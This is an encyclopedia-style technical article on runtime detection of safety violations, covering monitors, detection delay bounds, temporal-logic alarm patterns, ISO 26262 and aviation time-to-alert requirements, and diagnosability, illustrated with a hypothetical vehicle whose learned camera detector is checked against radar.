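# Runtime detection of safety violations in deployed learning systems

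## What does it mean to detect a safety violation while a system is running?

Runtime detection of safety violations means monitoring a system while it operates and raising an alarm when it breaks a stated rule. It matters most for systems with a learned component, which is a part fitted to data, such as a neural network that finds objects in camera images. Such a component can pass all its tests and still fail after deployment. Because violations may still happen, some safety requirements set a fixed time limit for detecting each one.

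Computer scientists usually call the field runtime verification. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define it as the study of how to check whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. Their definition covers only detection. Changing, delaying or blocking the system's actions to prevent a violation is a further step, called enforcement. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, warn that researchers disagree about whether "runtime monitoring" means the same thing as "runtime verification".

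### A hypothetical vehicle

A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) can illustrate most of the definitions. It has a radar, and a camera with a learned detector that must report any object in the vehicle's lane. Ten times a second, a separate program compares the detector's reports with the radar's returns, and it must raise an alarm within 0.5 s of an unreported object appearing. The vehicle covers 1.5 m between comparisons and 7.5 m in 0.5 s.

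*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a hypothetical but ordinary case in which a car's perception system, running at 10 frames a second, stops detecting an object for some interval before a monitor registers the failure.

### Traces, rules and verdicts

A **trace** is the time-ordered record of a system's states or events during one run. The vehicle's trace for a trip could have one row for each tenth of a second, recording whether an object was in the lane and what the detector reported. The contents of the rows limit which rules anyone can check. Bartocci and colleagues give the example of a traffic light whose trace holds only the order of the colours, which can't be used to tell whether green lasted 30 seconds.

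A **safety property** is a rule for which a finite part of the trace is enough to prove any violation. "The detector reports every object in the lane" is a safety property because a single moment with an unreported object violates it, whatever happens later. "The vehicle eventually arrives" is not a safety property, because the vehicle might still arrive however long the trip has lasted. Adding a deadline makes it one, since an hour of trace without an arrival is enough to violate "The vehicle arrives within an hour."

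A **bad prefix** is a finite trace that violates the rule however it continues. Formally, if L is the set of infinite traces that the rule allows, a finite trace u is a bad prefix when uv lies outside L for every infinite continuation v. A rule is a safety property exactly when every infinite trace outside L begins with a bad prefix. For example, if yellow must never directly follow red at a traffic light, the trace green, yellow, red is not a bad prefix, because it can still continue without breaking the rule. Adding another yellow makes it one, since the violation has already happened.

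A **monitor** is a program that reads observations of the running system and decides whether to raise an alarm. In the vehicle, it is the program that compares detector and radar. Its current **verdict** is violated, satisfied or not yet decided. While the lane is clear, the vehicle's monitor should return "not yet decided", because the next object may go unreported. According to Leucker and Schallhart, a good monitor should give no final verdict while some continuation of the run could still lead to a different one, and should give the final verdict as soon as all continuations lead to the same one. For a rule of the form "this never happens", the monitor therefore cannot return "satisfied" during the run if the system could still break the rule.

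Real monitors observe only part of a system's behavior. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, extends the definition to partial observation by giving the verdict "violated" only if every run compatible with the observations so far breaks the rule. Under this definition, no later observation can overturn a final verdict. The definition assumes a correct model of which runs are possible, but monitors for learned components often have to work without one. In that case, their alarms are judgements based on evidence and can be wrong.

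### Onset, delay and the two kinds of error

The **onset** is the moment the violation begins. If a crate slides into the vehicle's lane 12.00 s into the trip and the detector does not report it, the onset is at 12.00 s. The **detection delay** is the time from onset to alarm, so an alarm at 12.30 s has a delay of 0.30 s. The **detection bound** is the longest delay the requirement allows, here 0.5 s.

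A **false alarm** is an alarm raised when there is no violation. For example, the radar may pick up a metal drain cover, which the monitor then treats as an object that the detector failed to detect. A **missed detection** is a violation for which the monitor raises no alarm within the time bound. If the alarm about the crate comes at 12.60 s, the violation counts as a missed detection, even though a late warning may be better than none.

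Aviation has long used such bounds. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an entry in the European Space Agency's encyclopedia of satellite navigation, defines the "time to alert" as the maximum time from when the navigation system goes out of tolerance until the equipment announces it. ARAIM TSG's *ARAIM milestone 2 report* sets this limit at six seconds for one class of satellite-guided approach. Navipedia's convention differs from the one above because it does not count a navigation error as a failure if the error goes away by itself before the time to alert runs out, whether or not the equipment raised an alarm. Under the convention above, the vehicle's monitor would still have to raise an alarm if the crate slid out of the lane again after 0.3 s. Choices like this are made when the requirement is written formally.

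An alarm can be raised without delay and still come too late to prevent harm. For example, if a crate appears within a vehicle's stopping distance, even an instant alarm does not prevent the collision.

### Why testing and prior proof leave a gap

It would be better to find the fault before anyone drives the vehicle. Testing tries to do this by running the system on a finite set of inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. Model checking, the most automatic form of proof before deployment, examines every possible execution of a mathematical model of the system and either proves that they all follow the rule or produces one that breaks it. A monitor examines only the current execution and needs no model of the system to do so.

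Checking one execution also takes far less computation than checking all possible executions. Leucker and Schallhart point out that deciding whether a finite automaton (a simple state machine) accepts one trace is NLOGSPACE-complete, so fast algorithms exist for it. Deciding whether all the traces of one automaton belong to another is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for that.

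Testing is less effective for learned components because nobody can list the situations in which they behave differently. A tester can read an ordinary program's branches and write tests for them, but a detector has millions of fitted numbers, and its failures may depend on the light or an odd angle. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a July 2026 survey of robots and vehicles, reports that simulations are limited by the accuracy of their model of the world, and physical trials by scenario coverage, exposure and duration. Averages also hide rare failures. If a vehicle's detector finds 999 of every 1,000 objects in a test set, the score does not show whether the missed object is a distant traffic cone or a child. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) add in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that good results for a single model do not establish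 that the whole system behaves correctly, since information changes or disappears between sensor and action.

Proving that a neural network behaves as specified is still an open problem, according to the organisers of a yearly competition for programs that attempt it. The competition gives a fair picture of the state of the art. Each problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. In a typical problem, the program receives a network that reads handwritten digits and a picture of one digit, and must determine whether the network gives the same answer for every picture within a small numerical distance of that one. If the program finds a proof in time, the proof covers only those pictures.

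For the vehicle, the relevant set is "all camera images of a lane with an object in it", and no one knows how to write that as a condition on pixels. Cheng and colleagues similarly observe that the conditions in which a system is meant to operate often exist only implicitly, in the data that somebody collected. A smaller gap arises because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers. The two can disagree close to the boundary of a property, which is partly why Ladner and colleagues tightened their rules for 2026.

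Proof is still useful. Zheng and colleagues cite learned controllers for emergency braking that researchers verified together with a model of the vehicle's motion. Such a proof holds as long as its assumptions do, and a monitor can check some of them on the road.

Monitoring establishes nothing about runs that have not happened. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes it as accepting weaker guarantees in exchange for the ability to handle large systems. Leucker and Schallhart call a monitor built into the finished product "testing forever" and say it is complete in a certain sense. The monitor covers every execution that occurs, but it catches only the violations its observations reveal. Some rules depend on physical states that no sensor measures, and others take too much computation to evaluate in time.

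### Where the delay comes from

Even a correct monitor takes time to raise an alarm. The delay has four sources, and they call for different remedies.

The monitor often cannot observe the violation itself and has to wait for a visible consequence. In Bollig's examples, a system emits the symbol p at every step, and an invisible error may occur at some point. In one version, the system emits p once more after the error and then switches to r forever, so an observer knows of the error after exactly two steps. In another, the system can emit any number of further p's before the switch, so the observer always finds out eventually, but there is no fixed limit on the delay. In a third, the p's continue after the error and the observer never learns of it.

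This problem is acute for learned perception because, as Cheng and colleagues note, the running system has no ground truth about which objects exist. It needs indirect evidence, for example from a second sensor. The radar provides that evidence, but if it misses an object that the perception system has also missed, there will be no alarm.

A monitor that samples at intervals can't detect what happens between samples until it samples again. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026) derives a bound on the delay for a monitor that checks whether a robot's running software matches its design. Let δ be the time before observations fully reflect a change, h the longest gap between samples, and η the time needed to report. If a violation begins at time a and persists, the first sample at or after a + δ comes no later than a + δ + h, and the report follows within η, so the delay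 is at most δ + h + η. That monitor runs in five-second cycles, so h is a little over five seconds. The bound assumes that observations do become complete after δ. Without that assumption, no finite bound follows, because a missing part could stay "unknown" indefinitely.

For the vehicle, h is 0.1 s. If the radar needs 0.1 s to register a new object and reporting takes 0.05 s, the alarm comes within 0.25 s, half the allowance. The check is rarely the slowest step. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) measured monitors that ran in microseconds, excluding model inference and network time, which can take much longer. The sampling gap is a design choice, and *CIPS* (2026) criticises work on runtime checking for typically assuming instantaneous or fixed-rate checks instead of calculating the largest safe gap.

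**Statistical evidence.** The worst case of 0.25 s assumes that the monitor raises an alarm after a single disagreement between radar and detector. If the radar reports a phantom object in 1 comparison out of 100, then at ten comparisons a second the monitor raises a false alarm about every ten seconds, which is too often for practical use. Requiring three disagreements in a row reduces false alarms to about one in 28 hours of driving, provided the phantoms are independent of one another. The two extra comparisons add 0.2 s, which brings the worst case to 0.45 s. Requiring a fourth disagreement would exceed the bound.

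Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic, since a roadside sign that causes one radar error may well cause another a tenth of a second later. More careful methods limit the probability of a false alarm directly. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) sets such a limit for a learned function meant to separate a system's safe states from its unsafe ones. The limit holds whenever the monitor stops within a run.

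Some rules give the system time to comply, and a monitor cannot report a violation of such a rule until that time runs out. In simulated medical evacuations from the same tests of language-model agents, for example, the main monitor found violations at six points in the traces. A second checking program, which used a version of the rules without time limits, found five of them. It missed the sixth because every required clearance was present and the only violation was that the casualty's "golden hour" had run out.

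The vehicle's rule as stated has no such allowance, which is strict because the detector needs at least one camera frame to see anything. Suppose the rule allowed the detector 0.2 s to report a new object, with the alarm still due 0.5 s after the object appears. The monitor could use the 0.2 s to confirm the object by radar, so the worst case would remain 0.45 s. With an allowance of 0.5 s, the alarm would be due at the moment the violation began, so only a monitor that predicted the violation could meet the bound.

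## How is a requirement to detect within a fixed time written down?

A detection requirement names a condition and an alarm, and limits the time between them. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components*, give three patterns for writing such requirements. They identified the patterns with industry experts, for systems such as satellites and space rovers.

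In this notation, β is the condition to detect and A is the alarm. β can be a single fault, any one of several faults, or a sequence of events, provided that whether β holds at a given step depends only on the trace up to that step. Below, β is the violation of a safety rule.

### Three alarm patterns

The patterns use linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about the steps of a trace. G means "at every step", and → means "implies". F means "at this step or some later one", and F≤d means "at this step or one of the next d". O and O≤d are the equivalents for earlier steps. Xᵈ means "exactly d steps later", and Yᵈ means "exactly d steps earlier".

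| Pattern | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact delay | G(β → Xᵈ A) | G(A → Yᵈ β) |
| Bounded delay | G(β → F≤d A) | G(A → O≤d β) |
| Finite delay | G(β → F A) | G(A → O β) |

**Completeness** means that every violation leads to an alarm, and **correctness** means that every alarm corresponds to a violation. In the bounded pattern, completeness requires an alarm at the step of the violation or within the next d steps. Correctness requires that whenever the alarm is on, a violation occurred at that step or within the previous d steps.

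Bozzano and colleagues illustrate each pattern with a device that relies on two sensors, each with a backup battery. If a sensor's power supply fails, its battery can power the sensor for up to ten steps, so a bounded alarm with d = 10 leaves the device time to switch to the other battery. An exact alarm also shows when the supply failed, but the available observations may not be sufficient for one. The finite pattern suits a question about the past, such as whether a battery has ever run flat. It needs no deadline because no automatic repair depends on the answer, and its alarm stays on once raised.

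Any monitor that satisfies the exact pattern also satisfies the bounded pattern with the same d. The reverse is false, since an early alarm breaks the exact pattern.

### The vehicle's requirement

The hypothetical vehicle's trace has ten rows a second. Let u mean "an object is in the lane and the detector has not reported it". The bound of 0.5 s is five steps, which suggests d = 5. But a crate can slide into the lane just after one row, in which case u first appears in the next row, almost 0.1 s later. Five more steps would allow a delay of nearly 0.6 s. With d = 4, the alarm always comes within 0.5 s of the crate's arrival:

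G(u → F≤4 A) and G(A → O≤4 u)

The smaller d rejects a few alarms that were in time. Metric temporal logic, an extension of LTL to real time, avoids the rounding by stating the bound in seconds: G(u → F≤0.5 s A). More expressive notations can make requirements harder to analyse. Ouaknine and Worrell, in *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable*, prove that for one part of this logic, which includes time-bounded responses, an algorithm can always determine whether at least one trace satisfies a given formula. Engineers can therefore check whether a set of such requirements is contradictory before they build anything.

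The completeness formula also requires an alarm for brief violations, such as a crate that slides through the lane in 0.1 s, even though u may hold in only one row. A monitor that waits for three consecutive disagreements between radar and detector would not raise that alarm. Its worst case of 0.45 s applies only to violations that last long enough. The engineers could instead excuse violations that end by themselves, as satellite navigation does, by changing completeness to G(G≤4 u → F≤4 A), where G≤4 u means that u holds now and at each of the next four steps.

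A requirement can also measure time from the wrong event. *Bounded Response*, an entry in a collection of requirement patterns, gives the example that whenever a machine starts to assume a malfunction, the user learns of it within 11 time units. The time between the malfunction and the machine's assumption does not count. The equivalent for the vehicle would require an alarm within 0.5 s of a disagreement between radar and detector. A monitor could meet that requirement even if the radar and the detector both missed the crate, because they would not disagree.

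Whether any monitor could satisfy the formula depends on what the sensors can distinguish. The formula doesn't include that information, because u describes the road and not the sensor readings.

### Why both halves are necessary

An alarm that is always on satisfies G(β → F≤d A) for every β and d, since it is on at the step of each violation. An alarm that never comes on satisfies G(A → O≤d β), since there is no alarm to justify. Requirements in ordinary prose often state only the first condition, completeness. For example, "the system shall detect every unreported object within 0.5 s" allows an alarm that is always on. *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (Bozzano, 2017) also notes that completeness alone allows false alarms.

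Even a requirement with both halves can produce a useless alarm if the engineers' assumptions are wrong. If they assume that at most one fault will occur, an alarm that depends on two faults can never come on. Bozzano and colleagues therefore recommend checking, before building the monitor, that the stated assumptions allow at least one run in which the alarm comes on and at least one in which it is off at some point.

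The table below applies the vehicle's requirement to five short traces. The underlying rule is G ¬u, meaning that no object in the lane ever goes unreported. In traces with a violation, it occurs only at step 120 (12.0 s into the trip).

| What happens | Rule | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation, no alarm | kept | met | met |
| Violation at step 120, alarm at step 123 | broken | met | met |
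| Violation at step 120, alarm at step 126 | broken | not met | not met |
| Violation at step 120, no alarm | broken | not met | met |
| No violation, alarm always on | kept | met | not met |

The alarm at step 123 fully meets the detection requirement, even though the vehicle has already broken its safety rule. A detector that missed ten objects an hour would also meet it, as long as an alarm followed each miss in time. Limiting the number of violations takes a separate requirement.

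The alarm at step 126 fails on correctness as well as completeness, because the last four steps contain no violation. If the crate were still in the lane and unreported at step 126, the alarm would be correct but late. An engineer can replace O≤4 u with O u to record a late alarm as late but not false.

### Why the deadline makes the requirement testable

Bounded completeness is itself a safety property. Suppose u holds at step 120 and there is no alarm from step 120 to step 124. The trace has then violated G(u → F≤4 A) whatever happens afterwards, so the trace up to step 124 is a bad prefix. A test can therefore show that a monitor fails the requirement, and a second program can check the monitor while the vehicle drives, if that program can determine when u holds.

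Without the deadline, completeness becomes G(u → F A). Like "the vehicle eventually arrives", this is a **liveness property**, meaning that any finite trace can be extended to satisfy it. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç note in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* that no finite observation can refute it. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) concludes that "eventually" is rarely useful in practice, because people care about getting a result within, say, two seconds.

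The argument assumes that time keeps advancing. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) traces the safety-like character of bounded response to this assumption, which can fail in practice. If the vehicle's computer freezes at step 122, it stops writing rows, and the recorded trace never reaches the deadline at step 124. The trace then contains no proof of a missed detection, however long the vehicle keeps moving. A separate clock that keeps running when the computer stops would solve this problem.

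### Time intervals in road vehicles

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles, works with intervals on a timeline. It defines the **fault-tolerant time interval** as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. Niedermaier, Heisse and Wagner (2020), in *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems*, explain how engineers divide it up:

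- The fault occurs at t₁ and the system detects it at t₂. The time between them is the **fault-detection time interval**.
- The system's reaction ends at t₃, with the system in a controlled state. The time from t₂ to t₃ is the **fault-reaction time interval**.
- The fault-tolerant time interval ends at t₄, when the hazardous event could occur.

Detection and reaction together must finish before t₄. The detection bound is therefore at most the fault-tolerant interval minus the time the reaction takes.

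Niedermaier and colleagues adapted these intervals to internet-connected devices. In their case study, a monitoring service at the engineering company Bosch was losing messages intermittently. There was no mechanism to detect the losses, so nobody at Bosch noticed until a customer called the service desk, and the reaction could not start before that call.

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s when a crate appears 30 m ahead, and full braking slows the vehicle by 6 m/s every second. It needs 18.75 m to stop, so it must be braking fully within 11.25 m, which it covers in 0.75 s. If the brakes take 0.2 s after the alarm to reach full force, 0.55 s remains for detection, so the bound of 0.5 s is short enough.

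That calculation assumes that the hazardous event begins when the vehicle can no longer stop in time. If the engineers instead chose the collision, which would come after 2 s at constant speed, the same subtraction would allow 1.8 s for detection. By then the vehicle would be 3 m from the crate. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024), engineers can record the time of a fault definitively, but they rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. The paper proposes a hazard score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility, with the event beginning when the score crosses a chosen threshold. According to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), the standard requires engineers to identify and divide the interval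 but gives very little guidance on how to do so.

With learned components, it may also be unclear whether there was a fault at all. A detector can miss a crate even when its hardware is sound and its software runs as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes a system's nominal performance. Engineers can still use the intervals for a learned detector, but they have to state that timing starts when an object goes unreported.

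### Time-to-alert and integrity risk in aircraft navigation

Aviation adds a probability to the deadline. Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation*, describe a requirement with three numbers. The **alert limit** is the largest position error that the operation can tolerate. The **time-to-alert**, aviation's detection bound, runs from the moment the error exceeds that limit to an effective warning. The **integrity risk** is the probability that, during the operation, the system offers its position as usable, the error exceeds the alert limit, and no effective warning arrives within the time-to-alert. In symbols, with H for that combined event:

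Pr(H) ≤ required integrity risk

The table gives International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) requirements, as listed in the European Union's *Safety of Life for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024). The document describes EGNOS, the European system that corrects satellite positions and warns of errors in them. The *EGNOS Annual Performance Report 2025* (2026), by ESSP, the company that operates EGNOS, still measures performance against this document.

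| Operation | Time-to-alert | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Integrity risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En-route, oceanic | 5 min | 7.4 km | none | 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Non-precision approach | 10 s | 556 m | none | 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Approach with vertical guidance (APV-I) | 10 s | 40 m | 50 m | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach |
| Category I precision approach | 6 s | 40 m | 35 to 10 m | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach |

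An aircraft over the ocean has several kilometres of room and can wait five minutes for an alert, whereas one on a precision approach is close to the ground and can wait only six seconds. *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*, by Renazé, Bourga and colleagues, describes how EGNOS divides those six seconds into 5.2 s for the system and 0.8 s for the cockpit display. The system uses up to 3 s of its share to wait for the next observation and the next broadcast slot, and to send the message, which takes one second.

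Renazé and colleagues consider the position out of tolerance, and start the clock, once its error exceeds the protection level, an error bound that the receiver calculates. A receiver supports an approach only while this bound is below the alert limit, so their clock starts earlier than the one Yan and colleagues describe.

The integrity risk is the probability that a dangerous error occurs without a timely warning, so the monitor's permitted failure rate depends on how often dangerous errors occur. If they occur in one approach in 100,000, keeping the integrity risk at 2 × 10⁻⁷ means the monitor can fail to warn in time in at most 2% of those cases. If they occur in one approach in 1,000, the limit is 0.02%. A learned component's failure rate can change when its surroundings do, so an unchanged monitor that met the requirement last year may no longer meet it.

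A navigation system that always declared itself unusable would have no integrity risk, just as a permanent alarm satisfies completeness. ICAO therefore also sets separate limits on availability and continuity. For a Category I approach, the continuity limit is a probability of interruption of at most 8 × 10⁻⁶ in any 15 seconds. Unlike correctness in the bounded pattern, this limit also counts interruptions that have a genuine cause. EGNOS meets the integrity requirement but not the continuity requirement. Even in the core of its service area, the committed limit on interruption risk is 10⁻⁴ per 15 seconds, more than ten times the ICAO limit. The European Union considers that sufficient for civil aviation, and local authorities can add measures to handle interruptions.

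### Hard, probabilistic and average requirements

The same half-second can appear in three kinds of requirement. The probability in the table is only an illustration.

| Kind | Example for the vehicle | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | An alarm follows every unreported object within 0.5 s | One late or missing alarm |
| Probabilistic | In an hour of driving, the chance of an unreported object without an alarm within 0.5 s is at most 1 in 100,000 | Statistical evidence from many runs |
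| Average | The mean delay over an unlimited run is at most 0.5 s | No finite run |

**Hard requirements** can be written in plain LTL if the trace has regular steps. All three alarm patterns can be written this way, and F≤4 A is only an abbreviation for "A now, or at the next step, or at the one after", and so on up to the fourth. The abbreviation is useful when the bound is long. At ten steps a second, writing out a 30-minute bound in full would take 18,001 terms.

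A hard requirement is the easiest kind to test, but a monitor of a learned component often cannot meet it. The vehicle's monitor raises a false alarm about every 28 hours, so it eventually violates G(A → O≤4 u). It also violates completeness whenever the radar and the detector miss the same object. A realistic requirement for this vehicle would keep the 0.5 s deadline and set a permitted probability for each kind of error.

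**Probabilistic requirements** cannot be written in plain LTL, which can describe what happens in a run but not how likely the run is. They need a logic that can express probabilities and a model that supplies those probabilities. Yan and colleagues point out that nobody can observe the integrity risk directly. Engineers calculate it from assumptions about normal errors, which faults can occur and how often, and how errors from different sources depend on one another. One late warning is a reason to investigate these assumptions, but it does not prove that the risk exceeds its limit, because the limit permits rare failures.

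A requirement such as "at least 99% of violations so far had an alarm in time" describes a proportion within one run, not a probability. Plain LTL cannot express it, because checking it requires counts that can grow without limit, but it can express a fixed allowance such as "at most three missed detections in the whole run".

A requirement on the average delay can allow dangerously long delays. If 99 alarms come after 0.1 s and one comes after 40.1 s, the mean delay is 0.5 s, but the vehicle travels about 600 m during the longest delay. A finite test also cannot settle a long-run average, because later responses can always outweigh earlier ones. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) shows that, after any finite observation, the average response time can still turn out to be any non-negative number, or infinite. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) adds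 that putting any finite beginning before a run leaves its long-run average unchanged.

The average detection delay over a fixed number of violations, such as the first 100, is testable because the calculation ends. Averages also help in comparing statistical monitors, where a designer often wants the shortest mean delay for a given rate of false alarms. But a vehicle with 0.5 s to react needs a limit on each delay, or on the probability that a delay exceeds a set limit.

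## When do the available observations make detection within the bound possible?

A monitor can meet a detection bound only if every violation leaves some sign in its observations before the deadline. *Diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1995) defines this condition precisely for systems that change state through events, some visible and some hidden. A fault is **diagnosable** if there is a number d such that, d steps after the fault, every run with the same observations also contains the fault.

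Diagnosability requires only that some d exists, whereas a deadline fixes d in advance. If the hypothetical vehicle's sensors could take up to eight steps to reveal an unreported object, the violation would be diagnosable, but no monitor could always detect it within the required four steps.

### Critical pairs

Bozzano and colleagues call two runs a **critical pair** for a bound of D steps if the first has a violation at step k, the second has none up to step k + D, and the monitor's observations of the two runs are the same up to step k + D.

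Suppose a crate slides into the vehicle's lane at step 120, and both the learned detector and the radar miss it. In a second run, the lane is empty. The monitor receives the same data in both runs: no detection and no radar return. No monitor can be both complete and correct on such a pair:

1. A monitor's output depends only on its observations. These agree up to step k + D, so the output is the same in both runs up to that step.
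2. If the monitor is complete, it raises an alarm in the first run by step k + D.
3. It then raises the same alarm in the second run, where there has been no violation, so it is not correct.
4. If the monitor is correct, it stays silent in the second run up to step k + D. It is then silent in the first run too and misses the violation, so it is not complete.

A faster computer or a better algorithm does not help, because neither adds observations. Randomizing the monitor's decisions does not help either. If the monitor raises an alarm by the deadline with probability p in one run, it does so with probability p in the other. The chance of a missed detection in the first run is 1 − p and the chance of a false alarm in the second is p, so the two always add up to one.

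Bollig proves that critical pairs are the only obstacle to complete and correct monitoring. If there are none, a monitor is complete and correct if it raises an alarm as soon as all runs compatible with the observations contain a violation. In that result, an alarm is correct if a violation occurred at any earlier step. The bounded alarm pattern is stricter and requires the violation to lie within the last d steps. Two runs that both contain a violation can therefore still conflict if the violations are far enough apart.

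### Four example systems

The table adds a fourth system, D, to Bollig's three systems from earlier, in which p and r are visible and the error e is not. In the runs shown, the error comes at step 3. Each system can also emit p forever without an error.

| System | What happens from step 1 | What the observer sees | Smallest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | p, p, p with e, p, r, r, … | p, p, p, p, r, r, … | 2 steps |
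| B | p, p, p with e, p, p, p, … | p, p, p, p, p, p, … | none, never revealed |
| C | p, p, p with e, any finite number of p, then r forever | p, p, p, …, r, r, … | none, but always revealed |
| D | p, p, e alone, p, p, p, … | p, p, blank, p, p, p, … | 0 steps |

System A has a critical pair for a bound of one step but none for a bound of two. System B has one for every bound. So does system C, because it can keep emitting p after the error until any given deadline has passed.

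System C assumes that a run cannot emit p forever after an error, although every finite delay is possible. A plain finite-state model cannot express this assumption because it allows every infinite path through its states. If such a model has n states, there are at most n² pairs of states, so two runs that stay indistinguishable for n² steps after the error must revisit a pair. The model allows them to repeat that loop forever, which would leave the error undetected. Eventual detection therefore implies detection within a fixed bound in these models. A model that guarantees eventual detection but no bound must include an extra assumption that some delay always ends.

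In System D, a blank step reveals the error, but only because Bollig's observer registers every step, even a blank one. An observer that registered only symbols would see an unbroken series of p's and could not detect the error.

### The knowledge operator

The **knowledge operator** K expresses what the observations prove. K φ holds at a step if φ holds in every run that the system could have produced with the same observations so far. With O meaning "at this step or an earlier one", detection within D steps is possible exactly when the system satisfies

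G(e → Xᴰ K O e)

In words, whenever an error occurs, the observations D steps later prove that an error has occurred. System A satisfies this condition for D = 2 and system D for D = 0. Replacing Xᴰ with F gives the weaker condition G(e → F K O e), which system C also satisfies. System B satisfies neither condition.

If the model includes every run that can really happen, an alarm that comes on only when K O e holds is never false, because K φ implies φ. The vehicle's requirement is stricter because the violation must be recent, so the condition becomes G(u → F≤4 K O≤4 u). The vehicle and its sensors must satisfy that formula for both halves of the requirement to be achievable together.

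A single observer that can detect every error within D steps can also give an all-clear with the same lag. At each step of an error-free run, it can rule out any error at least D steps earlier. Bollig shows that this equivalence fails when several observers work separately. In one example, an error sends a signal to exactly one of two observers. That observer always detects the error one step later. Neither can ever give an all-clear, because an observer that has received no signal cannot rule out that the other has received one.

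### Systems in which only some violations are detectable

Many useful monitors work on systems that fail these conditions. Bozzano and colleagues give the example of a burnt-out light bulb, which nobody can detect until someone tries to switch it on. They therefore define **trace diagnosability**, which applies to a single violation in a single run. A violation is trace diagnosable if the observations in that run prove it within the bound. The weakened completeness requirement is

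G((β ∧ F≤d K O≤d β) → F≤d A)

which demands an alarm only for violations that become known in time.

In their example of a device with two sensors and two backup batteries, a leak in battery 1 is usually undetectable, because a battery in use loses charge anyway. But if the device switches both sensors to battery 2 while battery 1 is charged, battery 1 should stop supplying power. If its level still falls, it is leaking. The monitor has to record that battery 1 was charged before the switch, so one that uses only the latest reading would miss the leak.

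A **maximal** monitor has its alarm on whenever any correct monitor could. If τ is the condition that the alarm reports, such as O≤d β, maximality means G(K τ → A). Every correct monitor satisfies the converse, G(A → K τ), so a correct and maximal monitor has its alarm on exactly when K τ holds, meaning that its observations guarantee τ. It therefore meets the weakened completeness requirement.

A monitor can meet the weakened requirement and still miss violations. In system B, a monitor that never raises an alarm is maximal and meets the requirement, because no error ever becomes known. In the vehicle, the monitor would not have to report any crate that both the radar and the detector miss. Anyone relying on such a monitor also needs an estimate of how many violations fall outside the requirement.

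Sometimes the system can act to make a violation visible. *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis, 1998) designs the controller and the fault detector together, because the controller's choices affect which faults can be diagnosed. For example, a controller that switches the light bulb on once an hour makes a burnt-out bulb detectable within about an hour.

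### How hard it is to check diagnosability

Engineers can search a finite model for critical pairs before they build a monitor. They usually build a **twin plant**, which runs two copies of the model side by side and keeps only the pairs of runs with identical observations in which one run contains an error and the other does not. If such a pair can continue past the deadline, detection within the bound is impossible.

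The twin plant grows only with the square of the model's size, so the check takes polynomial time (*Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, 2019). The original tests took exponential time, according to *Revisiting delayed strong detectability of discrete-event systems* (2019). For a specific bound D, Bollig gives a polynomial-time result when the input size grows in proportion to D.

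Some versions of the test assume that the system never halts and never performs invisible events forever. *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021) points out that the standard twin-plant test can fail without both assumptions. Zhang (2026), in *A remark on diagnosability verification*, found that a 2011 paper had wrongly claimed to need neither. Adding an invisible loop at the final state does not always repair a model that halts, because the loop sometimes changes whether the system is diagnosable.

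Zhang also corrects the 2011 paper's claim that a polynomial-time test can decide whether each fault is detected by at least one of several separate observers. That problem is PSPACE-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely.

Deciding whether a system ever reveals a violation is harder than deciding diagnosability. The formula G ¬K O e means that no observation ever proves an error. Security researchers call this property **opacity** and want it for secrets, but for a safety monitor it means that no correct alarm ever goes off. Deciding opacity is PSPACE-complete. It is harder because more runs must be compared. A single critical pair refutes diagnosability, but refuting opacity requires a run with an error for which every indistinguishable run also contains an error.

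Detection within a bound and opacity differ even more in difficulty for timed automata, which are models with real-valued clocks. Bollig shows that an algorithm can still decide whether observations reveal every error within D units of time. The algorithm uses a twin plant with an extra clock that starts at the first error. Opacity is undecidable for these models, meaning that no algorithm can settle it for every timed automaton.

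Real time also affects how the monitor must work. In another of Bollig's examples, a faulty system emits an event before time 1, while a healthy one emits nothing until after time 100. If no event has arrived by time 1, the system must be healthy. A monitor that runs only when an event arrives cannot detect this until after time 100, so it needs a timer.

### Monitorability

Diagnosability concerns violations the observer cannot see directly, while **monitorability** concerns rules that a finite trace may not settle even if the observer sees everything. One such rule is "every request eventually gets an answer", because a missing answer may still come and a later request may go unanswered.

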